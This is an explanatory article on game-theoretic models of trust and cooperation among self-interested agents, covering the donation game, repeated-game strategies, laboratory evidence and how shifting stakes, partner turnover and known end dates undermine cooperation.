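# Trust among competing agents: when cooperation lasts and when changing environments erode it

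## What does it mean to trust an agent that has goals of its own?

Trust among competing agents is a topic in game theory, economics and computer science. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a program or an AI model. The agents gain by working together, but each could gain more by cheating the others, and the main question is when one can safely rely on another. Economists had formal models of reputation by 1982, and one of the first computational models of trust followed in 1994, according to *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation* (Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt, 2002).

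Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent orders parts from a supplier's sales agent every month. The supplier can ship good parts or pass off poor ones, and the buyer can pay or invent a dispute over the invoice. Both do well if the supplier ships good parts and the buyer pays. In any single month, though, the supplier saves money by shipping poor parts, and the buyer saves money by not paying. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how software agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, within limits that Walmart sets. People still negotiate for the suppliers, but using software on both sides would be a small change.

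Neither party in this example needs to be malicious. A self-interested agent pursues its own payoff and helps or harms others only as a means to it. An adversarial agent gains from the group's failure or was built to cause it. For example, a competitor's program might pose as a supplier so that the factory runs out of parts. Making cheating unprofitable will stop a self-interested supplier, but the saboteur may well carry on at a loss.

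### The donation game

The donation game reduces the example to a choice between two moves, cooperating and defecting. An agent that cooperates gives up c and gives its partner b, where b is larger than c. An agent that defects gives up nothing and gives its partner nothing. In this example, b is 3, c is 1, and both agents choose at the same time. Each cell below shows the buyer's payoff first and the supplier's second.

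| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Buyer defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the supplier cooperates, the buyer gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the supplier defects, the buyer gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases because it saves the cost c. The same reasoning applies to the supplier, so both defect and get 0, when each could have had 2 if both had cooperated.

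Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Mutual cooperation in a single round is not an equilibrium, because either agent would gain 1 by defecting. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The donation game is one form of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma.

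A buyer earns more by defecting whatever it believes about the supplier, even if it is certain that the supplier will cooperate. Confidence alone therefore cannot produce cooperation between self-interested agents who meet only once. It starts to matter when today's moves affect tomorrow's. The discount factor, γ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round relative to this one. It can also stand for the chance that there is a next round. If both agents always cooperate, each collects 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.9 and only 4 when γ is 0.5. Defecting earns 1 extra now but puts the payoffs from later rounds at risk, and whether that risk deters an agent depends on γ.

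### Cooperation, trustworthiness and trust

Cooperation is an outcome that an observer who can see the moves can record in each round. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent that others rely on: it will do what they rely on it to do, whether or not they trust it. Trust is the attitude of the agent that relies on another. Philosophers also distinguish trust as an attitude from trustworthiness as a property, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains. Reid and colleagues apply this distinction to AI agents and add that the grounds for trust differ from case to case. An organisation may know an agent directly, have a third party vouch for it, or have only its past conduct to go on, which an agent can stage.

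Theorists disagree about what makes an agent trustworthy. The political theorist Russell Hardin based trustworthiness on self-interest. In his account, trustworthy people want to keep the relationship going, so they treat the truster's interests as part of their own. The philosopher Annette Baier thought that trust requires relying on the other's goodwill, not just on their self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one objection to Hardin, which is that wanting to keep a relationship may not give someone a reason to protect everything the truster cares about. For example, a supplier who wants next year's contract will ship good parts, but might still sell the buyer's order data to a rival.

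The objection is fair, but self-interested agents lack goodwill by definition, so only something like Hardin's account can apply to them. An awkward consequence is that such an agent remains trustworthy only while it has an interest in being so.

The economist Harvey James argues in *The Trust Paradox* (2001) that if one agent trusts another because incentives make the other trustworthy, it is unclear what vulnerability remains, though vulnerability is supposed to be central to trust. A reasonable reply is that incentives depend on conditions the truster does not control. For example, a buyer who relies on a supplier's hope of future orders is vulnerable to anything that could end that hope.

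### Three definitions of trust

Computer scientists have mostly treated trust as an expectation. Mui and colleagues define it as a subjective expectation about another agent's future behaviour, based on the history of their encounters. For example, a buyer who has received eighteen good deliveries out of twenty might put the chance of good parts next time at about 0.9. In *Trust in multi-agent systems*, Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004) count such an expectation as trust only when the partner could earn more by defecting.

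A number of this kind is easy to compute and update, which probably explains its appeal to people who build systems. But people can also confidently predict bad behavior. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". The boss is perfectly predictable, so employees keep bad news to themselves. Mayer and colleagues therefore define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important to the truster, regardless of whether the truster can monitor or control it. By this definition, a buyer who fully expects the parts to arrive but refuses to pay a deposit does not trust the seller, because the buyer is unwilling to be vulnerable.

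Willingness is hard to observe from outside, however, whether in a person or in an agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Partly for this reason, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust by what an agent does, which is to monitor less. They build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that trust spares people the effort of working out every possible outcome. Monitoring means finding out what the other agent did, and this takes effort. A buyer, for example, must test parts to know whether they are good. If the buyer tests every delivery at first, and only one in four after a run of good ones, the buyer has come to trust the supplier, and an outsider can observe this change by counting the tests.

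*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's trustworthiness from how often others monitor it. On its account, complete trust means not monitoring the agent at all. This fits everyday intuition. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, someone trusts another person to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car the whole way, and no longer seems to trust the driver. A parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car can still trust the teenager, because preparing for a loss, unlike close surveillance, is compatible with trust.

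An agent that rarely monitors its partner doesn't necessarily trust it either, since an agent that always defects has no reason to check. Perret and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only strategies that monitor at first and monitor less later. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, addresses a similar problem with language models, some of which check far more than others even when they know nothing about their partners. Chen compares each model with a copy that has no memory of earlier games, and measures trust by how much less the model checks than the copy does.

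The definitions are more compatible than their wording suggests. Trust means relying on another agent at some risk. An agent that trusts another checks it less than it would check a stranger, and the usual reason for trusting is an expectation based on past encounters.

### Why cooperation does not measure trust

Economists have often measured trust by the amount of cooperation. In the Trust Game, a standard experiment, an investor sends some money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Researchers commonly treat the amount the investor sends as a measure of the investor's trust. Perret and colleagues object that this confuses an outcome with one of its causes. If trust is cooperation, the claim that trust increases cooperation is true by definition, and no experiment could show when trust makes a difference.

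Cooperation without trust is common. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. A buyer who keeps paying a supplier but tests every shipment is also cooperating with very little trust. Cook, Hardin and Levi argue in *Cooperation Without Trust?* that whole societies can function well without it. Sometimes the rules make trust in a partner unnecessary. Bidders in an open auction don't need to trust the auctioneer's character, because everyone hears the bids and the auctioneer cannot tamper with them. Ramchurn and colleagues call this system-level trust, as opposed to an agent's beliefs about a particular partner.

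An agent can also stop cooperating while its partner still trusts it. Perret and colleagues model one such strategy, which cooperates until its partner comes to trust it and then defects for good.

Their simulations also show that trust can be common without increasing cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation became more frequent when they added strategies that build trust and strategies that exploit it. They ran the same comparison on the stag hunt, a game in which an agent does best to cooperate if its partner does, so the only worry is that the partner might not. Trusting strategies were common there too, but cooperation did not rise unless agents sometimes made mistakes, because unconditional cooperators did well enough without giving up any payoff to check on their partners. A measure that equated trust with cooperation would have missed this. Since the simulated agents follow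 fixed rules about when to check, the result leaves open how often trust and cooperation differ in this way among people.

### What misplaced trust and misplaced suspicion cost

An agent may or may not trust its partner, and the partner may or may not be trustworthy. The table shows the loss from each combination in the donation game. Here, a trustworthy partner responds to cooperation by cooperating, while an untrustworthy one defects.

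| | Partner is trustworthy | Partner is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent trusts** | Both earn 2 a round and save the price of checking. The agent remains exposed if the partner changes. | The agent loses 1 a round and the partner gains 3, until the agent notices. |
| **Agent does not trust** | The agent pays for checks that find nothing, or stays away and gives up 2 a round. | The agent pays for checks or forgoes the deal, and avoids the loss. |

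Suspicion has drawbacks, even though it looks like the safe choice. Chen points out that an agent that never trusts uses its resources to re-check settled questions and may never act, while one that trusts too easily lets real failures spread. Both mistakes are also hard for the agent to notice, because if it has stopped checking, it learns late that its partner defects, and if it stays away, it never learns that its partner was honest.

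How confident an agent must be in its partner before relying on it depends on the payoffs. Suppose the agent can stay out of a deal and get 0, or cooperate, which means giving up c and receiving b if the partner also cooperates. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth qb − c on average, which is above 0 when q is greater than c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, q must be above 1/3. If c rises to 2, q must be above 2/3, so trusting the partner can become a bad bet even if the partner is as honest as before.

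Allen, Kizilcec and Redish (2026) note in *A mechanistic model of trust based on neural information processing* that many people trust the untrustworthy, and the judgement behind their trust need not be correct or even conscious. Careful agents with good evidence can make the same mistake. Philosophers call trust justified when it rests on good evidence and well-grounded when the other party is trustworthy. A buyer with twenty good deliveries on file has justified trust in the supplier. If a new owner took over last week and plans to run the firm down for cash, the buyer's trust remains justified until the news gets out, but it is no longer well-grounded, because the deliveries on file were made under the previous owner.

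### How environments change

A changing environment is any shift in payoffs, resources, partners, visibility or the agents themselves while the interaction goes on. The main kinds are these:

- Stakes: cooperation becomes more costly or cheating more profitable, as when one order is worth more than all the later ones.
- Time horizon: another round becomes less likely, for instance because a contract is about to end.
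- Partners: agents join and leave, and a seller of bad goods can come back under a new name.
- Visibility: checks become more expensive or less accurate, or news of a defection stops reaching others.
- Resources: a shared stock grows or shrinks, partly because of what the agents take from it.
- The agents themselves: a partner learns new behaviour, acquires new goals or starts to run on different software.

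## When is self-interest enough to sustain cooperation?

A buyer and a supplier who deal with each other only once both do best by defecting. If they deal every month, each can base its next move on the other's last one, so whoever defects today can lose the other's cooperation later. Game theorists call this direct reciprocity. It works only if the same two agents keep meeting, each finds out what the other did, and neither knows which round will be the last.

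The last condition matters because a known final order would remove the reason to cooperate on any order. If both knew that the tenth order was the last, neither would lose anything by defecting on it. Both would then defect on the tenth whatever happened on the ninth, so neither would have a reason to cooperate on the ninth, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. When there is always a chance γ of another order, this reasoning can't begin because no order is known to be the last.

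### The grim strategy

The harshest way to deter defection is the grim strategy, in which an agent cooperates until either agent defects and then defects forever. Suppose the supplier plays grim and the buyer is deciding whether to pay this month's invoice.

If the buyer cooperates now and in every later round, it earns b − c each time, which adds up to (b − c)/(1 − γ). If it defects now, it gets b once. The supplier defects from the next round on, the buyer can do no better than defect as well, and it gets 0 from then on. Cooperating is better when

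(b − c)/(1 − γ) > b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives b − c > b − γb. The b on each side cancels, which leaves γb > c, or

γ > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. When γ is 0.5, steady cooperation is worth 4 and defecting is worth 3. When γ is 0.3, steady cooperation is worth about 2.9, so the buyer defects.

The threat is also credible, because a self-interested supplier would want to carry it out. Once both agents are defecting, an agent that went back to cooperating alone would lose 1 a round and gain nothing. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) derive the equivalent condition for any prisoner's dilemma and point out that no punishment is stronger than grim's. So if γ is below 1/3 in the example, no other strategy can sustain full cooperation either.

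### Win-stay, lose-shift

A milder strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, in which an agent repeats its last move if its partner cooperated and switches if its partner defected. The agent therefore cooperates after any round in which both agents made the same move and defects after any other round.

Suppose both agents play this way and the buyer tries a single defection. In that round the buyer gets b. The supplier has lost, so it switches to defecting, while the buyer has won and sticks with defecting, and both get 0. Now both have lost, so both switch back to cooperating. The defection has changed only two rounds. The buyer got b and then 0, where it could have had b − c twice. Cooperating is better when

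(b − c) + γ(b − c) > b,

which simplifies to γ(b − c) > c, or

γ > c/(b − c).

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum discount factor γ at which grim and win-stay, lose-shift each sustain cooperation in the donation game. Win-stay, lose-shift needs more patient agents because its punishment lasts one round instead of forever. With a benefit of b = 3 and a cost of c = 1, its threshold is 1/2, so at γ = 0.4 grim deters defection and win-stay, lose-shift does not. If b is no more than twice c, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is at least 1, and it cannot sustain cooperation however patient the agents are.

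### The folk theorem

Patient agents can sustain many outcomes besides full cooperation. The folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it, describes the whole range. If the agents are patient enough, any achievable combination of average payoffs can last as an equilibrium, provided each agent gets more than it could secure if the others did their worst. In the donation game, an agent can always secure 0 by defecting, so every achievable pair of averages qualifies if both are above 0.

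Some of these outcomes are unfair. Suppose the buyer pays every month but the supplier ships good parts only every other month. The buyer averages 0.5 a round and the supplier 2.5. At γ = 0.9, this pattern is an equilibrium if both defect forever after any departure from it, because the buyer still prefers this bargain to none.

The theorem requires that the interaction have no known end, that γ be high enough for the outcome in question, and that the game stay the same from round to round. Agents must also learn, at least imperfectly, what the others did. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), note that a version of the theorem holds when everyone sees the same noisy signal of the moves, as long as the signal is informative enough. With three or more agents, the usual versions also require that the group be able to reward or punish each member separately.

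Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every value of γ, because an agent gains nothing by cooperating alone, however patient it is. Two very patient agents who each expect the other to defect will keep defecting, and both expectations will be correct. The folk theorem allows many equilibria, an abundance that the economist Jean Tirole called "an embarrassment of riches". It therefore shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict that it will happen, as Fudenberg and colleagues stress.

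### What one slip does

So far the agents have always done what they meant to do. But an agent can also defect by mistake, which is called a slip. For example, a careful supplier might ship a batch of parts that a faulty machine has ruined. The buyer sees that the parts are bad but cannot tell whether the supplier meant to cheat.

Tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat help show why this matters. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same, except that after a defection it cooperates anyway with probability q. The table shows what happens when the buyer and supplier use the same strategy and the supplier defects by mistake in round 2. The table uses q = 1/3, and each cell gives the buyer's move and then the supplier's, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

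| Round | Grim | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (slip) | C, D | C, D | C, D | C, D |
| 3 | D, D | D, C | D, C with chance 2/3, otherwise C, C | D, D |
| 4 | D, D | C, D | C, D with chance 4/9, otherwise C, C | C, C |
| 5 | D, D | D, C | D, C with chance 8/27, otherwise C, C | C, C |

When both agents play the grim trigger strategy, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. If each agent defects by mistake in one round out of a hundred on average, the pair is more likely than not to be defecting permanently after 35 rounds.

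When two agents both play tit-for-tat, one mistaken defection starts a feud, even though the strategy is supposed to be forgiving. If the supplier defects by mistake, the buyer defects in response, the supplier then retaliates, and they take turns defecting from then on. Each averages 1 a round instead of 2. A second mistake during the feud can lead both to defect every round until one cooperates by accident. If accidental defection and accidental cooperation are equally likely, each agent ends up cooperating about half the time, as if both were tossing coins.

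Another problem with tit-for-tat is that the buyer in round 3 would be better off not retaliating. At γ = 0.9, starting the feud is worth about 11 to the buyer, while letting the slip go is worth 20. If γ is above c/b, two agents who play tit-for-tat from the start have no reason to depart from it while nobody defects. But a self-interested agent would not want to carry out the threat to retaliate after a defection. Geng and colleagues require a strategy to be the best choice after every possible outcome of the previous round, so they do not count tit-for-tat as an equilibrium.

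The other two strategies recover from the slip. Under generous tit-for-tat, each retaliation has a one in three chance of being forgiven, and on average two retaliations follow the slip. Under win-stay, lose-shift, both agents defect for one round and then return to cooperation. In this example, the pair together lose an average of 6 points under either strategy, including the loss from the slip itself. Recovery time is fixed under win-stay, lose-shift, but it depends on luck under generous tit-for-tat, where the agents may recover at once or take much longer.

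### How much to forgive

If the supplier knows that the buyer will overlook bad parts, it can ship them on purpose. Against generous tit-for-tat, a single defection saves c now and costs b in the next round with probability 1 − q. It doesn't pay as long as

γ(1 − q)b > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the maximum q is about 0.63. It falls to 1/3 at γ = 0.5 and to 0 at γ = 1/3, which leaves no room for forgiveness. An agent with a less patient partner has to be stricter, even though strictness increases the losses from every honest mistake.

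Forgiveness can be exploited if it is predictable. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a partner who knows this can defect every other round without retaliation. In the example, the partner averages 2.5 a round and the tit-for-two-tats agent 0.5. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes this weakness and notes that generous tit-for-tat avoids it by forgiving at random. The paper also acknowledges that random forgiveness is unpopular as public policy. A company might likewise struggle to explain to its suppliers why it penalised only one of two identical late deliveries.

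Win-stay, lose-shift has a different weakness. Against a partner who always defects, it cooperates every second round and loses 1 each time, whereas tit-for-tat loses 1 only once. However, it also exploits partners who never retaliate. After an accidental defection against such a partner, it gets 3, so it keeps defecting. This harms the partner, but it keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading through a population and leaving it open to defectors. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported the strategy's unexpected success in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), which simulated mutation and selection among strategies that act partly by chance.

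Forgiveness also limits how far defection spreads. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, modelled agents who deal with several partners and sometimes treat one partner according to what another did. They placed one constant defector among 24 cooperators on a grid, with b = 3 and c = 1. When the cooperators played tit-for-tat, defection eventually spread to all of them. When they played generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, only those near the defector lost much. But the more often agents mixed up their partners, the less generous the cooperators could be without the defector earning more than they did.

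### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat owes its fame to two computer tournaments whose results the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1980. He invited people to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and every program played every other. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score in both tournaments, the first with 14 entries and the second with 63. It never outscored its partner in an individual match, because it never defects more often than its partner does. Axelrod credited its success to being "nice" (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving, free of envy and simple.

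The result holds up, with some qualifications. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code for the 63 strategies running on modern computers and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. Most of the rest went to a program by Otto Borufsen, which resembled tit-for-tat but could break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. They also found that the original field particularly suited tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries did well against more varied opponents and when moves sometimes went wrong. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) also concluded that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and how the winner was chosen. Tit-for-tat is a good strategy among opponents who mostly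 want to cooperate, but people often take a stronger claim from Axelrod's work.

### What people do

Experimenters can't make people play forever, so after each round a computer decides at random whether the game continues. The players know the probability that it will, which serves as γ. When a game ends, each player starts another with a new partner. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared such games with games of a fixed length and found that the prospect of further rounds made people much less opportunistic.

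Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey combines 15 papers, with 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. From these data they estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round under payoffs equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1:

| Experience | γ = 0.105 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to γ, but by the fifteenth game, cooperation differs by 61 percentage points between the lowest and highest values of γ. This probably explains why early experiments, in which people played only one game under each condition, found that repetition made little difference. The figures come from a statistical model, not a single experiment with these payoffs, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern.

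In the middle column, γ is 0.5, well above the grim threshold of 1/3, yet half of the experienced players still defect. Across all the experiments, 53% of players cooperated in the first round of the fifteenth game when cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 17% when it was not. These results are strong evidence against the assumption, often made by economists, that agents who can sustain cooperation will do so.

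### Why people defect when cooperation could last

The grim threshold tells the buyer what to do if it is sure that the supplier plays grim. A real buyer is not sure. Suppose it thinks that the supplier plays grim with probability p and otherwise always defects. If the buyer plays grim, it earns (b − c)/(1 − γ) in the first case and loses c in the second, after one wasted round. If it always defects, it earns b in the first case and 0 in the second. Playing grim is better when

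p > c(1 − γ)/((b − c)γ).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the buyer needs p above 0.75 when γ is 0.4, above 0.5 when γ is 0.5, and above about 0.06 when γ is 0.9. Exactly at the grim threshold, the buyer would need to be certain. Patience therefore not only makes the threat of punishment effective but also makes cooperation worth trying with a partner the buyer has little reason to trust.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested this with 266 students. Mutual cooperation paid each player 32, 40 or 48 points, and mutual defection paid each 25. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. The table gives the belief each condition required and how many players cooperated in the first round, over all games.

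| Points for mutual cooperation | Chance of another round | Grim threshold | Belief needed (p) | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | 0.72 | none is enough | 10% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 85% |

Cooperation is higher where the required belief is lower, apart from one reversal near the bottom of the range. The grim threshold predicts cooperation much less well. In the third row, most players defected even though the chance of another round was far above the threshold.

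Cooperation rates in the groups diverged as players gained experience. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, it fell from 29% in early games to under 6% in late ones. Where it was an equilibrium but worthwhile only for players who thought their partner was more than 50% likely to cooperate, it fell from 31% to 22%. Where a likelihood below 50% was enough, it rose from 47% to 71%, although it fell in some sessions.

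Luck seems to affect whether cooperation lasts. According to the survey, players were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their last partner had opened by cooperating, even though their next partner was usually a different person. A previous game that lasted 15 rounds instead of 5 added another 6 points, although the chance of continuing was the same. After a few early encounters, two groups with identical rules could plausibly end up with one cooperating and the other not.

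Direct evidence about beliefs is rarer. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) used an experiment in which 394 students chose a strategy for each whole game and said which strategies they expected others to choose. After each round, there was a 0.75 chance of another. Players with quite different beliefs may choose to always defect, some because they expect others to pick strategies at random and some because they expect others to defect. In Gill and Rosokha's earlier analysis of the same experiment, meeting a cooperative partner made players more optimistic and more cooperative.

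In the survey, how much people gave away in a separate game, where they had no strategic reason to give, predicted whether they cooperated only when cooperation was not an equilibrium. This suggests that kindness alone does not explain cooperation. Most players in one experiment said they wanted to earn the most points in the long run. In another, players who could choose a different move for the final round were more likely to defect in it. Self-interest appears to be enough for many people to cooperate, provided they expect it to be enough for their partners.

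### People who make slips

Fudenberg and colleagues added random errors to the laboratory game. In their main conditions, there was a 7/8 chance of another round and a 1/8 chance that the computer would reverse a player's move. Players saw what their partner had done but not what the partner had intended. They cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds when the payoffs allowed a cooperative equilibrium and in 32% when the payoffs did not. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a later replication succeeded.

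The players adapted to the noise mainly by punishing more slowly. After a partner's first defection, they still cooperated 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without noise. Few played tit-for-tat, and few played win-stay, lose-shift even where it was an equilibrium, perhaps because it requires cooperating right after mutual defection, which feels wrong. The common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before retaliating, as tit-for-two-tats does.

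Cooperation survived occasional slips reasonably well. When the benefit of cooperating (b) was four times the cost (c), the cooperation rate was 78% with no slips and 82% with a slip rate of 1/16, but it fell to 59% with a slip rate of 1/8. Lenient strategies were among the most successful wherever cooperation was an equilibrium, even though they can in theory be exploited. A substantial number of players in every condition still seemed to defect in every round, and they earned less than the cooperators in all the conditions where cooperation could last.

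## How do shifts in stakes, partners and visibility undo cooperation?

The folk theorem assumes that the game stays the same from round to round. In practice, some orders are much larger than others, partners leave, and inspections become less reliable. Agents often cannot control these changes, though they cause others themselves, for example by using up a shared stock.

It helps to rewrite the grim strategy's threshold as a comparison. An agent that defects saves c now but loses b − c in every later round, so cooperating is better when

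c < γ(b − c)/(1 − γ).

The left side is today's temptation and the right side is the value of future cooperation. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.35, the temptation is 1 and future cooperation is worth 0.35 × 2/0.65, or about 1.08. The buyer and supplier can cooperate, but only by a margin of about 0.08.

### When one round matters more than the rest

Now suppose that one order in ten, at random, is ten times the usual size, so that b is 30 and c is 10. Both agents learn the size of each order before they move, and they must either cooperate on the whole order or defect.

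If they cooperated on every order, each would earn an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 a round, and future cooperation would be worth 0.35 × 3.8/0.65, or about 2.05. But defecting on a large order saves 10, so the threat of losing future cooperation cannot deter defection.

Both agents can foresee this, so neither counts the large orders among the things it would lose by cheating on an ordinary one. It would lose only future cooperation on ordinary orders, which come up nine times in ten. That cooperation is worth 0.35 × 1.8/0.65, or 0.97, which is less than the temptation to cheat on an ordinary order, still 1. Cooperation therefore fails on ordinary orders too, although nothing about them has changed. The agents used to earn 2 a round and now earn nothing, even though the average order is worth almost twice as much as before.

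More patient agents would do better:

| Discount factor γ | Same stakes every round | One round in ten at tenfold stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | No cooperation | No cooperation |
| 0.33 to 0.36 | Cooperation in every round | No cooperation |
| 0.36 to 0.72 | Cooperation in every round | Cooperation in ordinary rounds only |
| Above 0.72 | Cooperation in every round | Cooperation in every round |

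The trouble comes from stakes that vary between orders. High stakes alone wouldn't cause it, because if every order were ten times larger, the ratio of c to b and the threshold would stay the same. The trouble also depends on the agents knowing the stakes in advance. If they had to choose their moves before learning the size of the order, the average temptation would be 1.9, which is less than 2.05, and they could cooperate every time.

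The example simplifies a model from Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*. In the model, firms sell the same product and keep its price high without a binding contract. Cooperating means charging the high price, so customers would be better off if the firms defected.

Suppose N firms each earn a profit of Π in a given period if all charge the monopoly price. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost NΠ, a gain of about (N − 1)Π. The others respond by selling at cost from then on, so the firm loses K, the value of all the future profits it would have made. The firms see current demand before they set prices, and demand in one period is independent of demand in the next. A boom therefore raises Π but not K. The firms can charge the monopoly price only as long as (N − 1)Π is no more than K. With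 five firms and a K of 100, for example, they can charge it until Π passes 25.

Beyond that point the firms can still cooperate in part by lowering the price until each earns exactly K/(N − 1), which removes the reason to undercut. If the cost of making each unit is constant, the price falls further as demand rises. In this kind of price war, no firm cheats or punishes another.

Rotemberg and Saloner also consider firms that can charge only the monopoly price or the competitive price. These firms compete whenever demand is high. Because they earn nothing in booms, K is smaller, so they can also collude in fewer of the remaining periods. The buyer and supplier have the same problem. If they could split a large order, they could safely cooperate on about a ninth of it, and the extra income would be enough to sustain cooperation on ordinary orders.

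The scope of the result depends on what a boom implies about future demand. Rotemberg and Saloner point out that if firms knew high demand would last, the fear of losing those good years might keep them cooperating. Even so, Bernhardt and Rastad (2014) report in *Country Cartels* that later theorists extended the result to demand that is correlated over time and to predictable cycles.

When partners deal with each other in several ways, what they gain from one kind of dealing helps to sustain the others. *Interactions across multiple games* (Bendor, Bolte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of police officers, who back each other up in danger but may also cover up each other's misconduct. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the temptation to let a partner down in the useful work is 1. If the partners do only useful work together, future cooperation is worth 0.75, so they don't cooperate.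 If they spend two-thirds of their time on work that offers chances to collude, future cooperation is worth just enough to sustain cooperation in the useful work. A crackdown on corruption could therefore make officers less willing to help each other in an emergency, but only where the useful work cannot sustain cooperation by itself.

### Shorter horizons and new partners

Turnover among partners lowers the discount factor. If an agent weights the next round by δ and its partner leaves after each round with probability r, the discount factor is γ = (1 − r)δ. Bendor and colleagues use this formula for teams that an employer reshuffles at random, assuming that new teammates know nothing about each other's past.

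For the buyer and supplier with a discount factor δ of 0.35, even a 5% chance of losing the partner each round (r = 0.05) lowers γ to 0.3325, which is too low to sustain cooperation. Agents with a δ of 0.9 can in principle sustain cooperation until r reaches about 0.63.

However, cooperation becomes risky at turnover rates well below those that make it impossible. If 40% of partners leave each round, γ falls from 0.9 to 0.54, and a buyer needs a 43% chance of meeting a grim partner, up from 6%, before cooperation is worth trying. High turnover therefore probably ends much of the cooperation that the grim threshold alone would allow.

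A declining business has the same effect as turnover because it makes the next round worth less relative to the current one. If each order is 10% smaller than the last, a γ of 0.35 is effectively 0.315.

Employers can use turnover to stop harmful cooperation while preserving the useful kind. Bendor and colleagues suggest that this is why shops and warehouses often reshuffle their workers, who might otherwise collude to steal, while police forces and armies keep teams together. Sometimes an employer can choose a rate of reshuffling that does both, but only if workers are more tempted to let each other down in the harmful dealings than in the useful ones, and if the useful dealings are frequent enough to sustain cooperation on their own and to outweigh the harmful ones.

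Some evidence from real firms suggests that patience matters. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) covers 524 cartels that US authorities prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and analyses the breakup of 247 of them. Cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, which is when future profits are worth less today. Two measures of financial strain in the cartel's industry did not predict breakup. The authorities ended many of these cartels, so the breakup dates are an imperfect record of when the members stopped trusting each other.

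### A known last round

A known end date damages cooperation more than a random one, even if the relationship lasts as long on average. Compare two contracts between agents who care as much about later rounds as about this one. The first has a 10% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts ten rounds on average. In every round, future cooperation is worth 18 and the temptation to defect is 1. The second lasts exactly ten rounds. Both agents know which round is the last, so cooperation unravels backwards from it, as in the earlier example of the tenth order, and they defect from the start.

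This can also happen in the middle of a long relationship. Suppose the two agents have cooperated for years under an open-ended contract, and the buyer announces that it will stop ordering in twelve months. In theory, cooperation ends on the day of the announcement, even though twelve profitable orders remain.

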